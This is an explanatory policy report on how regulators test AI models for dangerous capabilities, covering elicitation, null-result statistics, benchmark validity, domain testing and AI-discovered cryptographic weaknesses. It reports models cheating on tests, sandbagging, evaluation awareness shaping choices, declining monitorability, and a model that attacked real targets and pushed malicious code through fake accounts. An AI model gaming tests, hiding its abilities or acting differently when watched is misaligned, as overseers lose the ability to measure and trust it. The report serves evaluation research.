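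This account makes sense of both refusal training and content filters. Refusal training mostly reduces how often a model tries, not how often it succeeds when it does try. A perfect filter that blocked every harmful output would remove the harmful ability from the product but not from the model inside it. A regulator may care only about the product as long as the developer controls the filter. If anyone can download the model and run it unfiltered, the model's own ability is what matters.

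The definition works less well for a model that nobody could ever induce to try. Most people would say that such a model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and suggest also requiring that the model have some realistic way of reaching the result. Regulators are unlikely to face this case, since developers have not managed to make refusals that reliable.

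*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* adopts their definition, but Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, propose a different approach. They compare capabilities and propensities to the fragility of a glass. Engineers measure fragility by increasing the force until the glass breaks, and the average result of a few knocks would be a poor substitute. For a model, Voudouris and colleagues want testers to estimate

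p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of a behaviour v, given features π of the situation and θ of the model. To measure a capability, testers vary whatever makes the task harder, such as the number of digits in a sum. To measure a propensity, they vary the incentives, such as whether the user seems malicious or whether anyone appears to be watching.

On Harding and Sharadin's account, testers would look for the conditions in which a model does best, while on Voudouris and colleagues' account they would map how its success declines across many conditions. A regulator would learn more from the second approach. Testers could measure this decline on harmless tasks and extrapolate to dangerous ones with the same structure, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. But they would need to know what makes a task hard for a model, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that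 no mature theory of this exists. The demand levels in ADeLe are one attempt to measure it. For now, a regulator who needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous will usually have to look for a convincing success.

### Why failure shows less than success

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds in *some* set of conditions, so a tester can show the capability by finding one such set. Failing to find one rules out only the conditions tried, and nobody can try every prompt, tool and setting. Under their procedure, a tester concludes that a model lacks an ability if it fails in each of several sets of conditions, but a regulator should treat that conclusion as provisional.

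Successful results need checking too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing a single test doesn't establish a capacity. A program that produced words at random would occasionally get something right. A model may also have seen the answers before. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

Models also cheat on capability tests. AISI used a monitor to detect cheating and treats the detected rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed cases. In one test, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. Passing a test by cheating wouldn't show that a model has the skill the test was meant to measure, although it might show a different skill. Failing the impossible task, even repeatedly, wouldn't have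 shown that the model lacked the skill being tested.

Some scientists hold that behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines this rule as it applies to safety tests for abilities such as deception. Regulators can often avoid the dispute. For example, if a model reliably writes working attack code for new targets, the attacks do the same damage whether or not the model understands anything.

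**Elicitation** is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, further training and computing time. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, collect cases in which weak elicitation hid an ability. In one case, models tested on whether they recognise correct grammar often did worse when asked which of two sentences was better than when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence. In another, people had outperformed models on complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

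Tools can affect a test result as much as prompts do. Models did badly on letter puzzles that used a scrambled alphabet, and one team took this as evidence that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Another team replied that the puzzles required counting letter positions, which models did unreliably unless they could run code.

A model that fails a question can sometimes answer it correctly when given more computing time. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone putting glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Other researchers found in 2025 that allowing a reasoning model more written working improved its results on hard mathematics and science questions.

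AISI measured the opposite restriction in 2026 by giving models mathematics problems and allowing no written working. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was problems of about six minutes. The effect of a restriction can therefore change greatly between model generations, so a tester can't safely adjust a new model's score using a correction calculated from an old one.

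A regulator who tests a small model once could miss what it could do if another company trained it further. In the scores that Burden and colleagues compiled, a small DeepSeek model trained to imitate a stronger one beat a far larger Llama model. The two differ in other ways, so that training may not explain the whole gap. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they add that if very little extra training produces an ability, the original model probably had it already. The amount of training required could then be used to measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

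These results also complicate comparisons between models. Burden and colleagues want testers to allow every model the same tools, so that classifications are consistent. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions can handicap one model more than another, so a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best. Their approach is better for finding dangerous abilities, but it takes more work, and a developer that knows its own model well will apply it better than an outside tester.

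### What fifty failures rule out

Suppose that testers give a model 50 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. At 95 percent confidence, the testers can reject only values of p that would make this result less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they can't reject is therefore the solution of

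(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A model that succeeds almost 6 percent of the time could have failed every one of these attempts. For larger numbers of attempts, dividing 3 by the number of failures gives a close estimate of the highest success rate consistent with the result.

| Failures without a success | Highest success rate not ruled out | Successes at that rate in a million attempts |
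|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8 percent | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1 percent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 percent | 1 |

The true success rate may be zero. But a popular model receives so many requests that even a low rate could produce regular successes, although few of the requests are attempts at a dangerous task. If a model receives ten million requests a day and one in 100,000 is such an attempt, there are 100 attempts a day. At a success rate of 5.8 percent, about six would succeed every day. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, the model would pass a 50-attempt test 95 percent of the time, but an attempt would still succeed about once every ten days.

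A low success rate therefore means different things for different uses. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets one threshold below which success is practically impossible and a higher one above which the model solves a task reliably. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time falls between the two and would make a poor assistant. But in 100 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

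1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

A model that succeeds in 2 percent of attempts can still be useful to someone who can easily recognise a correct answer, for instance by running a program to see whether it works, because they can keep the successes and discard the failures. It is much less useful if each attempt requires an expensive laboratory experiment.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose that the 50 attempts consist of ten tasks with five attempts each, and that results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction gives

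50 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 17

The testers then have about as much information as from 17 independent attempts, and the highest rate they can't rule out rises to about 16 percent. Extra attempts also can't make up for weak elicitation. Three million failures with a bad prompt would give a very precise estimate of how the model performs with that prompt, but wouldn't show how it performs with a better one.

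### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A benchmark with many questions can still measure the wrong thing. **Construct validity** is the degree to which a benchmark's scores support claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. Researchers can judge this by checking whether the questions cover the important parts of the ability and resemble its use in practice. They can also compare scores across tests. If scores on a reasoning test correlate more strongly with scores on a vocabulary test than with scores on other reasoning tests, the test is probably measuring vocabulary.

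BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Harding and Sharadin report that other researchers traced much of this success to shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the two statements shared enough words. This shortcut fails on a pair like "the banker thanked the chef" and "the chef thanked the banker", and BERT's results fell when the researchers wrote questions that the shortcut would get wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that how much such a failure matters depends on what the tester wanted to know. It matters a good deal to someone who wanted to know whether the model understands language, but little to someone whose data always suits the shortcut.

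Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how common such problems are. They began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read these, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored its subject.

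Of the 445 articles, 78.2 percent defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2 percent reused questions from human exams or other existing sources. Reusing questions can distort a result. For example, examiners who forbid calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on their exam won't predict how well it calculates with large numbers. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

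Just 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. This matters when scores are close. If one model gets 82 percent on a 200-question benchmark and another gets 78 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points, so the second model could easily be as good as the first.

Bean and colleagues also describe a fairly good benchmark, GSM8K, which they consider generally valid for school mathematics. It consists of newly written problems, and its creators compared models over several runs. But models did markedly worse on a fresh set of similar questions, which suggests that some had been trained on the originals. GSM8K's creators also presented it as a probe of reasoning, but a regulator would need more evidence before treating a score as a measure of reasoning in general.

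The percentages in the review are approximate, because two reviewers who independently coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it can't include secret government tests such as the NSA's benchmark of hacking ability. There is no particular reason to expect those to be more valid, and outsiders can't check. Later work has begun to test validity more directly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the comparison between related and unrelated tests to 56 benchmarks.

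### Sandbagging

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call **sandbagging**. Developers could have a motive to arrange this, such as keeping a model out of a stricter legal class, but sandbagging is harder for testers to deal with when a model does it without its developer's knowledge.

There is little public evidence for that. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Several generations of models have appeared in the year since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists as a limitation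 of its assessment the possibility that they are stronger than the company believes.

Sandbagging would undermine the statistics of a null result, because the failures would not be evidence of what the model could do if it tried. Testers can look for inconsistencies, such as a model that solves hard problems in harmless chemistry but fails easy ones in a dangerous branch. They can also train the model a little more on the task. If its score jumps after far less training than the skill should take to learn, the model probably already had the skill. Neither check is conclusive, because a gap in the training data could explain the inconsistency and unusually fast learning could explain the jump. In December 2025, AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

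### When a model suspects a test

A model that sandbagged only in tests would have to recognise them. **Evaluation awareness**, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, has become common. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning.

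The 96 percent comes from an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects it is being watched may behave better than it otherwise would, which is a serious problem for that kind of test. Such awareness affects capability scores less directly, lowering them only if the model responds by trying less hard. Students know when they are sitting an exam, but the exam still measures what they can do because they want to do well.

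A model's awareness that it is being tested might lower its score in two ways. The model might sandbag, or deliberately hold back, possibly without leaving any visible sign. It might also take a question about pathogens for a test of its conduct and decline to answer, and testers who count the refusal as a failure will underestimate its skill. They can largely correct for this by analysing refusals separately, as AISI did in the sandbox experiment. Awareness could also raise a score, if a model that recognises an exercise looks for the answer key. The 96 percent figure shows that Mythos 5.2 often meets one condition for sandbagging. It doesn't show that capability scores are wrong, and testers would need separate evidence that the model had a reason to hold back and did so.

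How often a model is aware of being tested is also a poor guide to how much that awareness affects its behaviour. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its models during automated audits, it found signs in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 percent. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audits made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

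### Tests that resemble real use

Evaluators can address evaluation awareness by making tests more like ordinary work, with untidy files, realistic instructions and no obvious puzzle to solve. A model is less likely to recognise such a test, and its score should also be a better guide to its performance in practice. But safety limits how realistic a test can be. Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real hospital, and AISI's experience with Mythos 5 shows that a test can cause a real incident when the model has internet access.

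Testers can also measure the effect of awareness directly by running the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and comparing the results. If the capability scores match, awareness probably makes little difference to them, even for a model that suspects a test in nearly every run. The method works less well if the model recognises both versions as tests, so testers need some evidence of what it recognised. The model's written reasoning can provide some, but it is becoming a weaker source. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were declining, some faster than AISI had expected.

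Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model says it thought the situation was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment despite the model's talk of simulation.

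Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An improvement due to training should carry over to real use, but one due to test awareness may not.

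## Testing one domain at a time, and what it misses

Testers can build more realistic tests and learn more from failures when they know which ability they are looking for. This is one reason governments mostly test general-purpose models for a few dangerous skills, such as hacking, rather than try to map everything a model can do. This approach assumes that regulators can list the dangerous domains in advance and that testers can measure the skills in each one separately. Anyone who calls a model safe because it stayed below every limit also assumes the tests left out nothing important. In December 2026, two developers announced a discovery in cryptography that bears on all three assumptions.

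### Building a domain evaluation

A domain-specific evaluation starts with a harm scenario. Suppose testers worry that a criminal group with little technical skill will use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. They work out which skills the group would need from the model, write tasks that require those skills, and decide what level of success on them should lead to action.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) distinguish three steps in hacking: finding a flaw in a program, turning it into a building block for an attack, and combining such blocks into a complete attack. Their team at Anthropic was most concerned that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026, could also do the later steps. A model that only finds flaws may be as useful to people who repair software as to people who attack it, so a test of that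 ability alone could misjudge the danger.

The tasks have to get harder as models improve. AISI began tracking hacking skills in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag exercises, and now simulates attacks that take many steps. Two years before it tested Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access.

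Finally, someone has to decide what response a test result calls for. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to release the model widely but at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers.

The main attraction of testing by domain is that it identifies which abilities are dangerous. This let OpenAI restrict those abilities and release the rest. It could not have worked out what to restrict from a single score for overall ability. Experts can also check the result, since a security specialist can repeat an attack to see whether it works.

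In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) similarly argues that targeted tests give regulators a "concrete and actionable basis" for intervening, because they demonstrate a particular danger where a general score only suggests one. They can also catch a model that is unremarkable overall but dangerous in one field. For example, a test written with biologists could reveal that a model can help make a biological weapon, which a general reasoning test might miss.

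### One domain in Washington, four in Brussels

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 applies this method only to hacking. The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", a phrase the order doesn't define, and to set the level at which a model becomes "covered". A model's knowledge of biology or skill at persuasion doesn't affect whether it is covered.

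The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government. This early access is meant to help the partners secure critical infrastructure, so the main consequence of a high score is a head start for defenders. That works fairly well against hacking, because software companies can repair flaws before attackers get the same model. It would work much less well against biological threats because, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) point out in *The Next Mythos Moments*, developing vaccines and stockpiling equipment take far longer than the few weeks that may be enough to patch software.

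Officials completed the framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting about the framework agreed to the arrangement. The White House decided not to publish the framework, though the order calls only for the benchmark and the threshold to be secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will be covered. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that decline to take part could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

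Secrecy keeps the benchmark's questions out of training data, but it also prevents outside experts from checking whether the benchmark measures what it should, or even which skills it counts as "cyber". Being open to such checks is one of the advantages of testing by domain.

The EU's Code of Practice covers more ground. It is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Vanschoren, who worked from the Code's third draft, lists four systemic risks that developers must always assess:

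- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes an attack or accident easier to bring about
- harmful manipulation, meaning the targeted distortion of people's behaviour on a large scale, particularly over long conversations
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer oversee or control an autonomous model

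The Code also asks developers to look for other systemic risks that their models might pose, which partly answers the objection that any list will be incomplete. But developers have to decide where to look for these risks, whereas for a listed risk they know which experts to hire and which tests to run. A developer that searches less thoroughly for unlisted risks will also have fewer of them to report.

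### How good the existing tests are

Even for the four listed risks, the tests are uneven. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity quite a mature field, but says the evaluation of manipulation and loss of control is in its early stages. In one OpenAI manipulation test, for example, a model tries to persuade another model to transfer money. A model that does well may be good at persuading people, or only at exploiting the weaknesses of other models.

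Vanschoren cites a survey that includes 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only very specific problems, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Developers also have their own safety frameworks, which follow no common standard.

Many of these tests measure propensity more than capability. AI Luminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard by checking whether a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal help. Many models fail more than 10 percent of the time. A model that passes may still have the dangerous knowledge, which matters most if anyone can download the model. Meta's CyberSecEval combines tests of how well a model can attack others with tests of how easily an attacker can trick the model. A regulator would need those results separately, because the two problems require different remedies.

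Thorough tests are also expensive, so Vanschoren proposes testing in two stages. Every general-purpose model would first undergo a fairly cheap set of general capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. The targeted tests would follow for models that scored high, raised warnings, or were intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis. The rest would generally be exempt.

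This would save a lot of money, but it partly conflicts with Vanschoren's argument for targeted tests. If a model with modest general abilities can still be dangerous in biology, the cheap first stage could exempt it before any biologist examined it. The exception for sensitive uses would help only if the developer intended the model for such a use or said so. Vanschoren also accepts that fixed tests can miss unforeseen harms, and recommends monitoring after release and **red-teaming**, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Expert groups would update the tests, perhaps every six months.

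### Whether regulators know the dangerous domains in advance

Hacking was already an obvious danger when AISI began measuring it in 2023, but how models became so good at it was a surprise. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect something similar in biology, where developers who want models to do useful research may end up with models that can help design weapons.

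Testing by domain can cope with this kind of surprise, but only in domains that someone has thought to test. If biologists have already written a good test, it will detect a dangerous skill whether or not anyone meant to create it.

Governments may also choose domains for poor reasons. The June order covers hacking, and it followed months of alarm about Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call this danger "governance by streetlight", in which officials regulate the risks they happen to hear about and miss those that developers conceal. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (2026) similarly argues that the word "cybersecurity" can substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices.

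Domains also have unclear boundaries. Breaking codes is part of cybersecurity in the broad sense, but it takes quite different skills from breaking into a network, and a test of "hacking" might not include it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Cryptography keeps messages, payments and passwords private by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve. An attacker can get around it by exploiting a programming mistake in the software, or break it by finding a flaw in the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both. Mythos Preview had earlier found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and by July it was finding flaws in the algorithms themselves.

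Defenders can fix a programming error by updating the faulty software. But a flaw in an algorithm affects every system that uses it, and replacing the algorithm can take years because manufacturers have built it into hardware.

One of the July results concerned HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the underlying mathematics that made the method much easier to attack. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected cost of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a reduction of

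2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million times

The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The model read the literature, reasoned about the mathematics and ran calculations, without needing to break into anything.

HAWK was only a candidate, so nobody's data was at risk. The December findings were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were in the mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed a new and valid discovery affecting algorithms in use, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat,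 separate from Anthropic research*.

Three days later, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography. Web browsers, messaging services and banking apps use this method, which dates from the 1980s. According to the newspaper's sources, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI reproduced it in November. Researchers had told the models to look for weaknesses in current cryptography.

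### Whether a hacking test would have foreseen them

An ordinary hacking test would probably not have measured the ability behind these discoveries. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier researchers tested models on codebreaking. Some used toy ciphers such as Vigenère, which codebreakers defeated in the 19th century. Others used capture-the-flag exercises with a weakness planted by the organisers. A model that finds planted weaknesses may still miss one that mathematicians have overlooked for decades.

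A hacking test might still have flagged the right models. Mythos Preview was very good at both hacking and mathematics, and if the unreleased models were too, they could have counted as covered under the NSA's benchmark. But officials would then have prepared for the wrong problem, expecting a model that finds flaws in software and helping software companies patch them. The weaknesses found in 2026 require companies to replace the cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own replacement by several years, to the first half of 2027. A model trained mainly for mathematics might not have scored high enough on hacking to attract attention.

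The NSA's benchmark may include codebreaking, which has long been part of the agency's work. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders can't tell.

A test designed for codebreaking would have given a much better warning, and one existed by July. In CryptanalysisBench, a model receives the source code of a real cryptographic algorithm and submits a program that attacks it. The benchmark then runs the program against fresh secret keys, so only a working attack counts. Researchers already knew a practical attack for 49 of the 191 tasks. Fluri and colleagues tested five models, which broke between 32 and 42 of these 49. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, broke the fewest. Fluri and colleagues knew of no practical attack on the other 142 algorithms, but each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength.

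Some of those successes exploited gaps in an algorithm's specification, but others were new discoveries about its design. Two models independently found a way to recover the full key of the encryption scheme SpoC, using a flaw that, as far as Fluri and colleagues knew, nobody had reported before. The researchers also checked the models' working on the 49 known cases and found that many successes came from different attacks or variants, which suggests that the models weren't just remembering published papers.

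A regulator who saw these results in July would have had good reason to expect more serious discoveries. The regulator could not have predicted from them that elliptic curves would be affected, because the benchmark draws mainly on candidates from past US standards competitions and doesn't include the standard elliptic-curve methods now in use. A test can show that a model is good at finding weaknesses, but someone still has to have the model search for them to learn where they are.

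Codebreaking now has a good test that regulators can add, so defenders of testing by domain could reasonably say that this episode exposes a gap in the list of domains and not a fault in the method. But even with that test added, the list would still lag behind what developers had already found. Anthropic helped to build CryptanalysisBench so that others could continue its exploratory work. It says that in just one year, models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. That pace leaves little time to notice a new domain, write a test and put it into law.

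### Skills that testers can't easily separate

Codebreaking also shows how hard it can be to separate a dangerous skill from a harmless one. Anthropic presents its results as an application of the same abilities that let models solve open problems in pure mathematics. No regulator lists pure mathematics as a dangerous domain, and few people would want one to. But a developer that improves a model's mathematical ability may unintentionally make it better at codebreaking too.

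A developer can still restrict what it lets users do, even when the model's underlying ability is general. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. OpenAI planned the same kind of targeted response for Astra. Such restrictions depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

The opposite problem arises when harm requires several skills and testers measure each one separately. Suppose an attack has three steps and a model succeeds at each step half the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the attack is

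0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13

But if the model can try each step up to three times, its chance of getting through any one step rises to 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and its chance of completing the attack becomes

0.875 × 0.875 × 0.875 ≈ 0.67

With the same three test scores, an attack could therefore usually fail or usually succeed, depending on whether a failed attempt alerts the defenders. AISI addresses this by simulating whole attacks, which tests all the steps together.

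Single-domain tests are less likely to catch combinations of abilities across domains. A mediocre hacker who is very persuasive may not need to break into a network, because they can talk an employee into handing over a password. A hacking test with no people in it would miss this, and so would a persuasion test with no network to enter. Testers could build a scenario that included both, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of domains. Four domains form six pairs, and 20 form 190.

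### What it means to stay below every line

A model that scores below every limit may still have the abilities the tests were meant to measure. When an Anthropic researcher first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks on AES, a widely used encryption standard, it gave up on the task as impossible and reported that "there's nothing easy to find". The researcher told it that models tend to assume such problems can't be solved and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas and eventually succeeded, but a tester who had stopped after the first attempts would have recorded a failure.

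Test results also depend on the time and money available. The HAWK and AES attacks each cost roughly $100,000 in computing, far more than a tester would normally spend on one question. In CryptanalysisBench, Mythos 5 was clearly ahead of the other models only when it had enough computing time. A regulator who allowed each model an hour might have concluded they were about equally good.

Tests of dangerous skills also don't measure what a model chooses to do with its skills. The agents that left their test environments in the summer of 2026 caused harm because of such choices.

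Staying below every threshold therefore shows only that a model doesn't need the particular safeguards attached to those thresholds. That is enough for many decisions, but a developer that plans to let people download a model needs to know more, because it can't recall the model if a dangerous skill turns up later. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that attackers can remove the safeguards from such a model, so testers need to assume the safeguards will fail.

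### Searching without a list

Some methods test what a model can find without specifying the result in advance. The most familiar is red-teaming, which relies on experts to follow up whatever looks promising. In Anthropic's AES work, the model did much of that job. A researcher built a scaffold in which Claude could propose ideas and run experiments to test them, then asked Claude to beat the best published attack on a weakened version of AES that scrambles the data seven times instead of the usual ten. Claude found the main idea over three days, with only three substantial messages from the researcher. The finished attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attacks, though still far too slow to use.

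Anthropic then widened the search to other algorithms. It found an attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best published attack needed about 2⁸⁶ operations, far more than any computer could perform. On several other algorithms, including the SHA-1 hash function, the gains were less than tenfold.

These results are impressive, but the researchers chose the field in advance and left only the method open. So they are much weaker evidence that a search could uncover a danger in a field nobody had thought to examine. To look for such dangers, testers might have one model invent tasks in hundreds of fields, give those tasks to the model under test, and look closely at any field where it did unexpectedly well.

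The hard part would be checking the answers. Cryptography is unusually convenient because a computer can confirm that an attack recovers a secret key. Even there, checking can take longer than discovery. Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, but the attack is too slow to run from start to finish, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that even a computer-checked proof may not settle such a case, because a human expert often has to confirm that it proves the right statement. In biology, checking a model's proposal could require dangerous laboratory work.

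A search that finds nothing shows even less than a failed test of a known skill, and a regulator can't easily compare two models that explored different things.

### The case against testing broadly

Critics of broad testing can argue that its results are too vague to support a decision. A regulator who learns that a model can write working attacks on hospital software can warn the hospitals and ask the developer to restrict that ability, but has no obvious order to give after learning that a model is unusually good at mathematics. A developer can also challenge a specific finding by rerunning the test, which is much harder to do with a general impression that a model is powerful.

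Broad testing is also expensive. A large developer can afford $100,000 for one attack, but a regulator could not pay that for every question in every field, and it would also need experts to check the answers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say that neither the US government nor outside testing organisations are ready to evaluate models on a large scale before release, even for the risks they already know about. The money for a broad search might do more good if spent on better biology tests.

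Testing more domains also produces more false alarms. Suppose each test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models, and the errors are independent. With four domains, the share of harmless models that at least one test flags is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

With 20 domains, it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The real figure would be lower if the tests tended to flag the same models. Even so, a regulator who kept adding domains would have to raise each test's threshold for flagging a model, and would then miss more of the dangerous models.

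These are strong arguments against using a broad search to decide whether a company may release a model. They are weaker arguments against searching at all, because a search that starts out vague can still end with something experts can check. In the cryptography case, the researchers' exploration led to a specific finding, and the companies responded by telling the US government, restricting access to the details and starting to replace their own cryptography sooner.

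What happens next depends on whether the law covers the finding. Developers that follow the EU Code have agreed to look for risks beyond the four it names, so they should assess an unexpected danger. The June order would not cover a model with alarming skills in biology but ordinary hacking skills, so US officials would have to rely on some other power, as the Commerce Department did that month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that if nothing obliges a developer to report such a discovery, its executives might hesitate to tell the government, especially after seeing how it treated Anthropic.

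## General capability as one score built from benchmarks

A regulator can compare two models broadly by giving both the same varied set of tests and combining the results into one number, a **general capability score**. This works only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, as they generally do. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks in maths, coding, reasoning and other subjects rank models. For a typical pair of benchmarks, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means both put the models in the same order. Pairs from different subjects agreed almost as well (0.68) as pairs from the same subject (0.79).

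Regulators could use a few cheap maths and science tests to decide which models need expensive tests for dangerous skills such as hacking, but only if scores on the two kinds of test are correlated and remain so in the next generation of models. The correlation among exam-style tests doesn't establish either condition.

### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis is a common way to turn many scores into one. Suppose researchers have tested 50 models in maths and programming. They can plot each model as a dot, with its maths score on one axis and its programming score on the other. If the scores rise together, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The line that runs lengthwise through the cloud is the first principal component, and a model's position along it is its general score. The second component runs at right angles to the first and measures the remaining differences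 between models, such as one being better at programming than is typical for its general score.

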